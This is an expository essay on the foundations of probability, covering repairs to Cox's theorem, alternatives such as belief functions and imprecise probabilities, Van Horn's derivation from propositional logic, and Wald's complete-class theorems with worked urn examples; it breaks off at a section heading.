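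Van Horn's universality requirement is close to this last version. It requires a dense set of plausibilities such that, for any three of them, some state of information gives those values to a chain of three propositions. Van Horn argues that a logic of plausible reasoning should apply to any subject, as ordinary logic does, and that mathematics would have made little progress if every new topic had needed new rules of logic. The rules should at least work for three unrelated propositions, whatever their plausibilities.

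Van Horn also denies that a finite set of propositions limits us to finitely many plausibilities. Suppose we know only that a point lies somewhere on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, and we ask whether it lies on the vertical side. If equal lengths are equally likely to contain the point, the answer is 1/4 for a triangle 4 units wide and 3 tall, and 1/3 for one 3 wide and 4 tall. The proposition is the same each time, but its plausibility varies continuously with the triangle's shape. (Van Horn has it approach certainty for very tall triangles. In fact it approaches 1/2, because the sloping side becomes almost as long as the vertical one, but the argument only needs a continuous range.)

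Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, make a weaker assumption, called refinability. It lets us divide any proposition that isn't certainly false into subcases, using a plausibility that already occurs somewhere else in the problem. We divided w4 this way with the bag of balls, using the 3/5 from the first row. They argue that whatever process led the reasoner to a value in one place could also occur in another, and that if this produced a contradiction, the original assignment would be at fault. Together with strict increase and a function G for "or", refinability is enough to prove Cox's result when there are finitely many plausibility values.

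Surprisingly, this condition is not enough when there are infinitely many propositions. Arnborg and Sjödin cite a counterexample and respond by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. A reasoner could then consider something possible but less likely than one in a million, one in a billion or any other such fraction. They add that someone who maximises expected utility can treat plausibilities as equal if they differ only by an infinitesimal amount.

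Terenin and Draper replace density with a requirement that rules that work for one roll of a die must also work for several separate rolls. This rules out Halpern's example, because three separate copies of it would supply 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 together. They also claim to prove strict increase instead of assuming it, but this appears to be a mistake. The three-valued reasoner satisfies all five of their axioms, however often we roll the die, because any combination of results is still certain, ruled out or neither. Their version seems to need strict increase as an additional assumption.

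Apart from the direct assumption about F and S, all of these repairs assume that a rule for combining plausibilities should work beyond the problem at hand. So they give someone who cares about a single finite problem no reason to change their mind unless they also want their rule to extend to other problems. It seems reasonable for a reasoner with many interests to want this. Someone who used one rule for medicine and another for the weather would still need some way to judge "the patient has flu and it will rain tomorrow".

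### Snow's correction

Halpern originally charged Cox with overlooking the need for associativity to hold at all values. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had made the assumption that defeats the counterexample. In a 1999 message to a mailing list, Snow located the assumption on page 6 of Cox's 1946 paper, just after equation (8). Snow wrote the message because a colleague had been criticized for relying on a theorem now thought to be in doubt.

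In *Re: Cox's Theorem*, Halpern (1999) was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right about the 1946 paper, but maintained that this changed neither the technical results nor their interpretation. In the later paper, Halpern argued that, if anything, it made Cox's theorem less attractive because the assumption is so strong. Snow took the reply as an admission that Halpern had not produced a counterexample to a theorem of Cox.

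I think both are right, because they answer different questions. Cox's conclusion follows from Cox's premises, including the one on page 6. Halpern's example shows that the proof needs this premise, so many later authors who left it out did not have a valid proof.

### Very many propositions, finitely many degrees of belief

A capable reasoner would consider far more than twelve possibilities, which limits how far examples like Halpern's can depart from probability. Suppose the reasoner can also consider n tosses of a fair coin, and gives the usual probabilities to their results, alone and in combination with w4. No set of results has probability exactly 3/5, but some sets have probabilities just below and just above it, 1/2ⁿ apart. Because F is increasing, 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 must both lie between the plausibilities of w4 combined with each of these sets. Those plausibilities are 5/19 ×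 1/2ⁿ apart, so δ must be less than 5/2ⁿ. Ten tosses limit δ to about 0.005, and thirty limit it to about five billionths.

This calculation covers only examples with Halpern's pattern of ratios. Halpern conjectured more generally that any reasoner who satisfies Cox's assumptions is "close" to a probabilistic one, but did not settle how to define closeness.

Having finitely many degrees of belief is a separate problem, and adding propositions makes it worse. If F is strictly increasing, each further uncertain proposition makes a conjunction less plausible, so a reasoner with a fixed list of values eventually runs out of lower ones. For example, a reasoner might multiply probabilities and round to the nearest whole per cent. Adding a 70% condition to a 1% claim then gives 0.7%, which rounds back to 1%, so the claim stays at 1% however many such conditions we add. The result also depends on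 how the propositions are grouped. Combining 70%, 70% and 1% from the left gives 49% and then 0%, while combining them from the right gives 1%. No change of scale turns this rounded multiplication into exact probability theory.

Halpern objects that every known version of the theorem excludes reasoners with only finitely many degrees of belief. Van Horn replies that Halpern never explains why anyone would want to restrict degrees of belief in this way. That is a fair reply if we are designing an ideal logic, but a physical reasoner with a finite memory has only finitely many degrees of belief whether or not anyone wants the restriction. For such a reasoner, the theorem can at best hold approximately. The reasoner who rounds to whole per cents is doing probability with small errors, though these matter a lot for rare events, since no later evidence can raise the probability of a claim once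 it has been rounded down to 0%. The three-valued reasoner also has finitely many degrees of belief but doesn't follow probability theory even approximately, so we can't tell from a reasoner's finite memory alone whether it is approximately probabilistic.

None of this shows that another way of handling uncertainty works better. Halpern's reasoner uses probability theory with a tiny, arbitrary distortion that has no known benefit. Halpern's own answer to what the counterexample implies about using probability was "Not much", and in a later message to the mailing list (1999) Halpern professed to be "a fan of probability" who did not find these arguments for it convincing. The counterexample does weaken the inference from "this reasoner is consistent" to "this reasoner is probabilistic". To make that inference for a particular system, we would also have to show that it combines plausibilities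 by one strictly increasing rule over a wide enough range of propositions. That is easier to believe of a general-purpose reasoner than of a program that only chooses among a dozen diagnoses.

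## Whether a degree of belief must be a single number

The repairs to Cox's theorem all keep its assumption that a reasoner gives each proposition a single real number. Van Horn considers this arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesian and other approaches to plausible reasoning. Any two real numbers have an order, so of any two propositions one must be at least as plausible as the other, even if they concern unrelated subjects and rest on different kinds of evidence. Halpern calls this property, universal comparability, a strong assumption. Using real numbers for plausibility can look harmless because we also use them for distances, times and temperatures.

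If a degree of belief is a single number, and Cox's function S gives the plausibility of not-A from that of A, then evidence for A must also count against not-A. Van Horn notes that the two assumptions are connected, because if the plausibilities of A and not-A could vary independently, we would need two numbers to describe our uncertainty about A.

### Sirius, Ellsberg's urn and unrelated hypotheses

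Glenn Shafer, who developed one of the main rivals to probability theory, asked whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. Most of us have no idea. If we express this by giving "life" and "no life" equal probabilities, life gets 1/2. But if we list three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets), equal probabilities give life 1/3, although we have learned nothing about Sirius. Shafer preferred to give both "life" and "no life" a degree of belief of zero. Cox's scale doesn't allow this, because giving "no life" the lowest value would make life certain.

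Daniel Ellsberg's urn, published in 1961, raises a related problem. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it has a winning colour:

| Winning colours | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
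| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because if red is more probable than black, then "red or yellow" is more probable than "black or yellow". People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know. But we can infer their beliefs from these preferences only if they always bet on what they consider more probable. Someone could think all three colours equally probable and still have these preferences because they dislike unknown chances.

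Universal comparability is hardest to accept for unrelated hypotheses. Many people couldn't say whether it is more plausible that next year's Booker Prize winner will have over 400 pages or that France has an undiscovered cave more than 50 kilometres long. If they found the two equally plausible, then changing the first to "over 400 pages, or this coin lands heads ten times in a row" should put it slightly ahead. Yet many of them would be as unable to answer as before, which suggests that the two hypotheses were never equal. A Bayesian can reply that we may be bad at reading our own degrees of belief. If we can't tell by hand which of two heavy boxes weighs more, adding a coin to one won't help, yet both boxes have definite weights.

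There is some evidence that requiring comparability causes problems in practice. Regoli discusses Peter Fishburn's review of cases where people's comparisons violate de Finetti's axioms for ranking events by probability. In most of these cases, the inconsistency seems to depend on requiring people to rank every pair of events.

### Belief functions

A Dempster–Shafer belief function divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities, instead of among the possibilities themselves. Write m(B) for the share that goes to the set B. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and the empty set gets nothing. Then

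- Bel(A), the belief in A, is the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies inside A;
- the upper value of A is the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A, which equals 1 − Bel(not-A).

A belief function for Ellsberg's urn can assign 1/3 of the total belief to "red" and 2/3 to "black or yellow", without dividing the 2/3 between black and yellow. Bel(black) and Bel(yellow) are then both 0, but Bel(black or yellow) is 2/3, so belief is not additive. For complete ignorance about Sirius, the function assigns all the belief to the set of all possibilities.

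In a 1999 mailing-list debate about Cox's assumptions, Kathryn Laskey gave the example of a doctor who has a belief of 0.000001 that a patient has lung cancer and 0.95 that the patient doesn't, leaving 0.049999 uncommitted. On hearing that the patient has a cough, the doctor might raise the belief in lung cancer to 0.00001 by drawing on the uncommitted part, and leave the belief in its absence at 0.95. This is impossible if, as Cox assumes, a function S determines the belief in a proposition from the belief in its negation, because S would have to map 0.95 to both 0.000001 and 0.00001.

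Van Horn had objected in the same debate that evidence for A must be evidence against not-A. He and Laskey disagreed about what the number measures. Laskey compared belief to proof. Before anyone settles a conjecture, we have no proof of it or of its negation, so proving A takes no proof away from not-A. A belief function extends this idea to partial support. Van Horn replied that Cox's condition on negation was meant for theories with one scale, running from certainly false to certainly true, and expressed no opinion about theories with two. Cox's theorem doesn't apply to belief functions, so it doesn't show that they are inconsistent.

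### Possibility theory and imprecise probabilities

Possibility theory, which Dubois and Prade helped to develop, gives each possible state of affairs a number from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. The possibility of a proposition is the highest number among the states in which it holds. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Suppose a train gets 1 for being on time, 0.6 for being late and 0.2 for being cancelled. "Not on time" has possibility 0.6, so "on time" has possibility 1 and necessity 0.4. If we hear that the line is clear and lower the number for "late" to 0.3, the possibility of "not on time" falls to 0.3, but that of "on time" stays at 1.

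Possibility theory also has no function S that determines the possibility of "not A" from the possibility of A. In its most common version, the possibility of "A and B" is the smaller of the possibility of A and the possibility of B given A, so the theory also violates Cox's requirement that F, the function that combines these two values, be strictly increasing.

An imprecise probability is a set of ordinary probability functions. We can summarise it by the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each proposition. For Ellsberg's urn, the set has one member for each number of black balls from 0 to 60, which gives the ranges in the table above. One proposition is more plausible than another if it has the higher probability in every member. Red is more probable than black in members with fewer than 30 black balls and less probable in those with more, so red and black are incomparable.

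Every member of the set obeys Cox's product and sum rules, so this theory gives up only the single number. But the ranges themselves do not obey Cox's assumption about conjunction. Suppose a set has two members. One assigns 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B given A, and the other assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B given A. Both then assign 0.16 to "A and B". If one member instead assigns 0.2 to each and the other assigns 0.8 to each, the ranges for A and for B given A are still 0.2 to 0.8, but "A and B" now ranges from 0.04 to 0.64. The same two ranges can therefore go with different values for "A and B", so no function F of those ranges could give both results.

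Critics also object, for example, that imprecise probabilities can lead people to pass up sure gains, or that we have no good way to score their accuracy. These objections concern choice and scoring, not Cox's conditions. Newer theories build on imprecise probabilities, including a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism.

Belief functions and imprecise probabilities can give the same ranges before new evidence and different ranges after it. Suppose we learn that the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is not yellow. Before this, every probability function in the set gave red exactly 1/3. If there are b black balls, conditionalisation now gives red a probability of 30/(30 + b), so the values in the set range from 1/3 to 1. Dempster conditioning, the usual rule for belief functions, instead moves the 2/3 on "black or yellow" to "black". Red then gets exactly 1/3 and black exactly 2/3, as if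 we knew that all 60 of the other balls were black.

Laskey was not convinced that Dempster conditioning is justifiable, but found that interval theories with other updating rules tend to give intervals that are too wide and hard to narrow.

### Certainty factors

A scheme can use one number per proposition and still fail to meet Cox's other conditions. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, used certainty factors, which run from −1 (the evidence refutes a diagnosis) to 1 (the evidence establishes it). The streptococcus rule that Cheeseman discussed came from work on this system. If some findings support streptococcus to degree 0.7, "not streptococcus" gets −0.7, so S exists and is S(x) = −x.

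MYCIN gave "A and B" the smaller of the separate certainty factors for A and B, which fails in cases like Jaynes's example of blue and brown eyes. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz used Cox-style conditions to compare certainty factors with other schemes.

MYCIN's rule for combining evidence was better. Two independent findings with positive certainty factors x and y together give x + y − xy, so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.99. David Heckerman showed that this rule is Bayes' theorem on another scale. A finding that multiplies the odds by 10 is assigned the factor 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Two such findings multiply the odds by 100, so their combined factor is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. On this reading, a certainty factor measures a change in belief rather than a degree of belief.

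### The replies of Jaynes and Van Horn

Van Horn's main answer to the Sirius problem is that Shafer's two lists describe different states of information, an argument he believes originated with Jaynes. If we know of no connection between life and planets, there are four combinations, and life is present in two of them, so its probability is 1/2. If we then learn that life requires planets, we cross out "life without planets". Life is then present in one of the three remaining combinations, so its probability drops to 1/3. Shafer uses this extra fact in his second list without stating it.

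This removes the contradiction but does not give us a probability for life near Sirius. Most people who answered 1/2 already knew that life needs somewhere to live, along with many other relevant facts that neither list includes. Van Horn admits that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no general agreement on which to use. Jaynes's method of swapping labels, which worked for the balls in the urn, sometimes allows several answers and sometimes none.

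Critics also complain that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. We might give heads a probability of 1/2 for a penny we have carefully examined, as in Jaynes's example, and also for a bent coin we know nothing else about. Jaynes dealt with this using what he called the A_p distribution, which the web article *Ap distribution* (2024) describes as a probability about a probability. For each number p from 0 to 1, A_p is a proposition that would fix the probability of A at p, whatever else we knew. We spread our belief over these propositions, and the probability of A is the resulting average of p.

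For the examined penny, nearly all the belief goes to p = 1/2. For the bent coin, we might spread it evenly from 0 to 1, which also averages 1/2. If ten tosses then all land heads, the penny's probability of heads hardly changes, while the bent coin's rises to 11/12. So a Bayesian can record the amount of evidence in how the probability would respond to new evidence, rather than in the probability itself. Laskey preferred this approach to belief functions. But an even spread is also a definite choice, and someone who saw no reason to make it could use a set of different spreads instead, which is again an imprecise probability.

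In a 1999 reply, Van Horn argued that belief-function theory rests on what Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, mistaking features of our own thinking for features of the world. He said that if probabilities describe our information, it is absurd to put upper and lower bounds on them, as if we were unsure what we knew. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks there is a true probability of life near Sirius and that the interval estimates it. It has less force against someone who uses the interval itself to describe weak information.

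The remaining defence is pragmatic. Van Horn reports that Jaynes defended universal comparability on these grounds, and adds that a single number is the simplest choice and lets us maximise expected utility, while two-number theories have no equally simple decision rule. These are good reasons to build a reasoner that uses single numbers, but the argument for Bayesianism needs to show that a reasoner that doesn't use single numbers is inconsistent, and they don't show that.

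### A theorem that does not start with numbers

A more ambitious reply is to derive the single number instead of assuming it. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, treats plausibility as an extension of classical logic. A plausibility function takes two formulas, a premise and a query, and gives a value for how plausible the query is if the premise is true. The values can be objects of any kind, and nothing requires that we can rank every pair of them. Van Horn makes four requirements:

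1. We can replace the premise with a logically equivalent one, and the query with one that is equivalent given the premise, without changing the plausibility.
2. Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of a query that doesn't mention it.
3. Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing. Information is irrelevant if it is not self-contradictory and shares no symbols with the premise or query.
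4. If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

A truth assignment is a way of making each symbol true or false. Van Horn proves that, up to a change of scale, the plausibility of A given X must be

(number of truth assignments that make both A and X true) / (number that make X true).

We can try this on Sirius with three symbols, for planets, gas giants (large planets like Jupiter) and life. The premise is that life requires planets and that a gas giant is a planet. Five of the eight truth assignments satisfy it:

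| Planets | Gas giant | Life |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

Life therefore has plausibility 2/5, and planets have 4/5. If we also assume that there is a gas giant, only the last two rows remain, so life has plausibility 1/2. The product rule holds because "gas giant and life" has plausibility 1/5, which is 2/5 for a gas giant times 1/2 for life given a gas giant.

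The proof starts by naming the five rows t1 to t5, which requirement 2 allows, with t1 and t2 for the two rows that contain life. By requirement 1, we can replace the query "life" with "t1 or t2". We can also rewrite the premise to say that exactly one of the five names is true, followed by definitions of planets, gas giant and life in terms of those names. The query no longer uses the three old words, so requirement 2 lets us delete their definitions. Life near Sirius is now exactly as plausible as drawing a marked ball from an urn of five balls, two of which are marked.

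Next, we add the irrelevant information that exactly one of seven other things is true. This splits each row into seven, so 2 out of 5 has the same plausibility as 14 out of 35. Similarly, 3 out of 7 has the same plausibility as 15 out of 35. By requirement 4, "one of the first 14" is strictly less plausible than "one of the first 15". We can compare any two fractions this way, so we have derived universal comparability instead of assuming it.

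The urn idea came from Clayton and Waddington, who wanted to replace Cox's less intuitive conditions. By Van Horn's account, they proved the density assumption and the strict increase of F as theorems, and didn't need to solve Cox's equations for F and S. One of their eleven assumptions is that consistently renaming symbols leaves plausibility unchanged. They too got the ratio of favourable cases to all cases, but only for certain urn-like problems. Van Horn derives the renaming rule from requirements 1 and 2, and shows that every premise and query reduces to an urn.

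### What the four requirements exclude

Complete ignorance, in Shafer's sense, gives the same value to everything the premise leaves open, like the reasoner with three degrees of belief in the previous section. It satisfies the first three requirements but violates requirement 4, which makes life near Sirius strictly less plausible than planets near Sirius. A reader of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's online summary of the result, objected that this requirement is strong, since it gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. The reply was that the premise contains all our information, so if it does not rule a world out, we have no basis for giving that world a probability of zero.

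That is convincing if zero means "ruled out", but for Shafer, zero belief only means that we have no evidence in favour. A reasoner also needs infinitely many plausibility values to satisfy Requirement 4, because a premise can contain a chain of implications of any length. No reasoner with a finite memory can therefore fully satisfy it.

Requirement 2 excludes reasoners who consider "life" and "no life" incomparable. If we have no information about either, we can define "lifeless" as the negation of "life" and rewrite everything in terms of "lifeless" without changing its form, so "life" and "no life" must be equally plausible. The requirement therefore implies that two propositions are equally plausible whenever our information is symmetric between them, although it looks like a rule about abbreviations. Defenders of incomparability deny this implication. They would say that having no reason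 to favour either proposition is different from having reason to think them equally plausible.

The requirement has this effect because Van Horn's plausibility function takes only the two formulas as input. He acknowledges that some background information might be "soft", such as a tendency for two propositions to go together, and leaves open whether formulas can express all of it. For example, someone who thinks a voice on the telephone sounds slightly Scottish has evidence about where the speaker grew up, but it's not obvious which formula would express that evidence.

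The result also depends heavily on which facts we include. Before we mentioned gas giants, life had plausibility 1/3 and planets had 2/3. Adding that gas giants are planets raised these to 2/5 and 4/5, although we learned nothing about Sirius in particular. If we had listed ten kinds of planet this way, each of which might be present or absent, planets would have plausibility 2,048/2,049. Requirement 2 doesn't prevent this, because it only covers symbols that we define completely, and "a gas giant is a planet" doesn't specify when there is a gas giant.

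Van Horn would presumably blame the premise, since anyone who knows about ten kinds of planet also knows more about how common they are. His example of Bertrand's boxes shows how a fuller premise can help. One box has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver in both, and one has gold in one drawer and silver in the other. We open a drawer of the middle box and find gold. If we consider only that box, it must be the gold box or the mixed one, which suggests a probability of 1/2 that the other drawer has gold. If we list every arrangement of all three boxes that fits what we saw, there are six, and the other drawer has gold in four of them, which gives the correct answer of 2/3.

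### Carnap's objection to equal weights

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered weighting all truth assignments equally, but rejected it because it makes learning from experience impossible. Suppose we examine nine ravens, all of them black, and ask whether a tenth is black. If the premise contains only these observations, two truth assignments remain, one where the tenth raven is black and one where it is not. The probability that it is black is therefore 1/2, as it was before we saw any ravens. Carnap wrote that adopting this method would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

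This also follows from requirement 3. "Raven 1 is black" and "raven 2 is black" share no symbols, so under that requirement the first is irrelevant to the second. Carnap's own preferred function violates the requirement. In this simple case, it spreads belief evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens, so after nine black ravens it gives the tenth a probability of 10/11 of being black.

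Van Horn replies that Carnap left the background information out of the premise. We can learn about some ravens from others only if we believe that something connects them, and we can add this belief to the premise using hidden variables. In a small version of his construction, exactly one of three hypotheses is true: no ravens are black, half are, or all are. Each raven is also in one of two hidden states. Under the hypothesis that half are black, a raven is black in one state and not in the other.

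For two ravens, this premise allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 truth assignments. The first raven is black in six of them (two under "half" and four under "all"), and both are black in five (one under "half" and four under "all"). So seeing one black raven raises the plausibility that the other is black from 1/2 to 5/6. With many more hypotheses and hidden states, we can get as close as we like to Carnap's preferred function.

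The reply shows that equal weights are compatible with learning, but also that the theorem does little to determine what a reasoner should believe. By adding hidden states, we can produce any prior whose probabilities are fractions. To give streptococcus 0.7, for example, we can say that exactly one of ten hidden cases is true and that seven of them involve streptococcus. Choosing a prior then amounts to choosing a premise. Jaynes would have accepted this, since he held that different rules for learning correspond to different prior information. But it means that two reasoners can satisfy all four requirements, see the same ravens and reach very different conclusions, as they can under Cox's theorem.

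### Proofs that assume classical logic

The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects to an assumption that these proofs share. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), he examines the theorem's logical assumptions and concludes that it does not show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. In *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?* (2008), he argues that the case for uniqueness depends on controversial assumptions about the nature of uncertainty, and gives examples of uncertainty that he considers non-probabilistic.

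A central issue is the law of excluded middle, under which every proposition of the form "A or not-A" is true. Cox's proof relies on classical logic to equate "not-not-A" with A. Van Horn's truth assignments make every symbol either true or false, and all four of his requirements preserve features of classical logic.

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, considers a colour swatch on the borderline between red and orange. Some people hold that there is no fact about whether such a swatch is red, and therefore that "it is red or it is not red" is not true either. They can hardly accept that rationality requires them to be certain of that sentence. Williams adds that even someone undecided about classical logic has reason to doubt this requirement.

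Changing the logic changes the rules for degrees of belief. Suppose we think a swatch is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline, and we count both "red" and "not red" as untrue in the borderline case. Our degree of belief is then 1/2 in "red" and 0 in "not red". In one three-valued logic, "red or not red" is also untrue in the borderline case, so our degree of belief in it is 1/2. The degrees of belief in "red" and "not red" still add up to the degree of belief in "red or not red", but that total is no longer 1.

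In supervaluationism, another theory, "red or not red" is true wherever we draw the line between red and orange, so it gets 1 and additivity fails. These are the values of a belief function with half its belief uncommitted. Williams reports a theorem by J. B. Paris that, for a simple propositional language, averaging supervaluationist truth values over the ways things might be gives exactly the Dempster–Shafer belief functions. Paris also extended the betting argument for probability to such logics, so people who follow the adapted rules cannot be made to take a guaranteed loss, as long as the bets pay out according to the adapted truth values.

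Quantum mechanics provides another example, because some measurements cannot be made together and propositions about their results do not all fit into one classical system. Holik, Plastino and Sáenz (2018), in *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories*, describe how applying Cox's method to these propositions leads to quantum probabilities, which are ordinary probabilities only within a single experiment.

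Van Horn set out to extend classical logic, so his 2017 theorem does not answer Colyvan's argument. In a comment exchange on *probability theory does not extend logic*, a reader argued that a single number is inadequate, citing intuitionistic logic, in which excluded middle does not hold in general. Van Horn cited the theorem in reply, but a theorem about classical logic can't settle what someone who rejects that logic should do.

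Van Horn's earlier paper handles vague statements better, by separating degrees of truth from degrees of plausibility. "Jim is tall" can be partly true even when we know Jim's exact height. "Jim is over six feet tall" is either true or false, though we may be unsure which if we have only seen him sitting down. If someone tells us that Jim is tall, we can reason about the proposition that they said so, which is also either true or false. A Bayesian can still reason about plenty, including almost everything we could settle by measuring or counting. But this distinction doesn't answer Ellsberg, because every ball in his urn is definitely red, black or yellow.

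## Complete-class theorems with finitely many possible worlds

Cox's theorem doesn't apply to someone who refuses to give each proposition a single number. The statistician Abraham Wald started instead from choices and their results. His theorems don't require the chooser to have degrees of belief. Probabilities appear only at the end, to describe which choices are not needlessly bad.

*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that under weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes-optimal rule that does at least as well in every possible world. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) built a general theory around results of this kind. Wald thought that in many problems we cannot assume a prior exists, and that where one does exist we usually don't know it. He studied Bayes-optimal rules mainly because they kept appearing in the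 theorems, not because he wanted to promote priors.

### Worlds, observations, actions and risk

In one of Wald's examples, someone must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting only a sample. The possible worlds are the possible proportions of defective units. The observations are the results of the inspection, and the actions are "accept" and "reject". A loss function L gives the cost of each action in each world. A decision rule d says which action to take after each observation x, for example "reject if more than two of the twenty units are defective". The rule's risk in world w is its expected loss there:

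R(w, d) = sum over x of P(x|w) × L(w, d(x)).

(Wald also added the expected cost of the inspection.) The problem specifies the probabilities P(x|w), called likelihoods, but no probability for w itself.

The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* contain an example small enough to work out completely. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and we have to say which urn it was. Saying "urn 2" when it was urn 1 costs 10, and the opposite mistake costs 6. If we say "urn 1" only for green, we are wrong about urn 1 30% of the time, a risk of 3, and wrong about urn 2 20% of the time, a risk of 1.2. There are eight rules of this kind:

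| Say "urn 1" for | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Optimal if the prior for urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour | 10 | 0 | below about 15% |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | about 15% to 55% |
| Blue and green | 1 | 3.6 | about 55% to 71% |
| Every colour | 0 | 6 | above about 71% |
| Red and green | 2 | 3.6 | never ("blue and green" dominates it) |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 | never ("green" dominates it) |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 | never ("green" dominates it) |
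| Red and blue | 7 | 4.8 | never ("green" dominates it) |

The four admissible rules are each optimal for some range of priors, and the four dominated rules are optimal for none.

### The theorem in both directions

Suppose there are finitely many worlds and the chooser can randomise between rules. Then:

1. A rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior with no zeros is admissible.
2. An admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

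The first statement is easy to prove. If another rule dominated the Bayes-optimal one, it would have lower risk in at least one world and no higher risk in any. Since every world has a probability above zero, the dominating rule would have lower average risk, so the original rule would not have been optimal.

The prior must have no zeros because a Bayesian who is certain of one world doesn't care what happens in the others. *The main theorems of decision theory*, another set of notes, gives an example in which the available risks run from 1 to 2 in one world and from 0 to 1 in the other. Someone certain of the first world is as happy with risks of (1, 1) as with (1, 0), which is also available and dominates it.

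If the actions and observations are also finite in number, every dominated rule is dominated by an admissible one. The Bayes-optimal rules therefore form a "complete class", which gives the theorems their name, and someone who considers only those rules never misses a better one. This can fail when there are infinitely many actions, even with only one world. In an exercise from the lecture notes *Decision Theory (2003)*, we pick any positive number a and incur a loss of 1/a. A larger number always gives a smaller loss, so every choice is dominated and none is Bayes-optimal.

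Rougier (2015) warns in *Statistical Decision Theory* that an admissible rule is not necessarily better than every inadmissible one. Saying "urn 1" for every colour is admissible and saying it only for red and green is inadmissible, but someone who thinks the urns equally likely expects to lose 3 with the first rule and 2.8 with the second. Rougier adds that a statistician can reasonably keep using an inadmissible rule if nobody knows which rule dominates it.

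### Getting a prior out of a hyperplane

To prove the second statement, we treat each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the n worlds. Let S be the set of points for all rules, including randomised ones. Using one rule with probability q and another with probability 1 − q gives a point on the line segment between their points. S therefore contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

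Suppose an admissible rule has risks r = (r₁, …, rₙ), and let Q be the set of all points that would dominate r, whether or not any rule achieves them. Q is also convex, and it shares no point with S because r is admissible.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can divide two convex sets that don't overlap. (In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and in three it is a plane.) In symbols, there is a vector v = (v₁, …, vₙ), not all zeros, and a number c such that

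- v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ ≥ c for every point x in S;
- v₁y₁ + … + vₙyₙ ≤ c for every point y in Q.

The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary. The point r is in S, and points of Q come arbitrarily close to r, so r lies on the boundary and v₁r₁ + … + vₙrₙ = c.

None of the numbers in v can be negative. If v₁ were negative, we could start from r and lower the first risk until the weighted sum rose above c, and the new point would still be in Q.

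We can therefore divide each number in v by their total. The results are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a prior. Under this prior, r's average risk is c divided by the total, and no point in S has a lower average risk. The rule is therefore Bayes-optimal, which completes the proof.

To apply these steps to the two urns, suppose we always say "urn 1" for green and "urn 2" for red, and for blue we say "urn 1" with probability 9/22. The risk is then 24/11, or about 2.18, whichever urn it was. This is the minimax rule, the one with the smallest worst-case risk. Its point lies on the line 1.2x + y = 4.8, which joins (3, 1.2) and (1, 3.6). The vector (1.2, 1) is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by 2.2 gives a prior of 6/11 for urn 1 and 5/11 for urn 2.

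With prior probabilities of 6/11 for urn 1 and 5/11 for urn 2, every point on the line has the same average risk. Moving along the line removes 2 units of risk under urn 1 for every 2.4 it adds under urn 2, and these changes cancel in the average because 6/11 × 2 equals 5/11 × 2.4.

### Why the chooser has to be able to randomise

In *Complete Class*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Demski (2018) uses an example to show what randomisation contributes. There are two worlds, no observations and three options, whose values in the two worlds are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Higher values are better.

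Neither of the other options dominates (2, 2), since each is worth only 1 in one of the worlds. But no prior makes (2, 2) optimal. If the first world has probability p, then (1, 10) has an expected worth of 10 − 9p and (10, 1) has 1 + 9p. These add up to 11, so at least one is 5.5 or more. A chooser who can't randomise could therefore take an undominated option without being describable as Bayesian.

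If the chooser can toss a fair coin to decide between (1, 10) and (10, 1), the expected worth is 5.5 in both worlds, which dominates (2, 2). Taking (1, 10) with any probability between 1/9 and 8/9, and (10, 1) otherwise, also dominates (2, 2).

However, the coin improves only the expected worth in each world. After the toss, the chooser holds either (1, 10) or (10, 1) and may end up with 1 instead of the guaranteed 2. Someone for whom anything below 2 is a disaster would refuse the toss. A defender of the theorem can reply that 1 is then the wrong number for a disaster. This reply works if the numbers are utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured how good an outcome is by the gambles a person would accept in exchange for it. But using such utilities assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility when the chances are known. The theorem then extends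 this to cases where the chances are unknown, which is a weaker result than deriving expected utility maximisation from dominance alone.

### When the prior needs zeros

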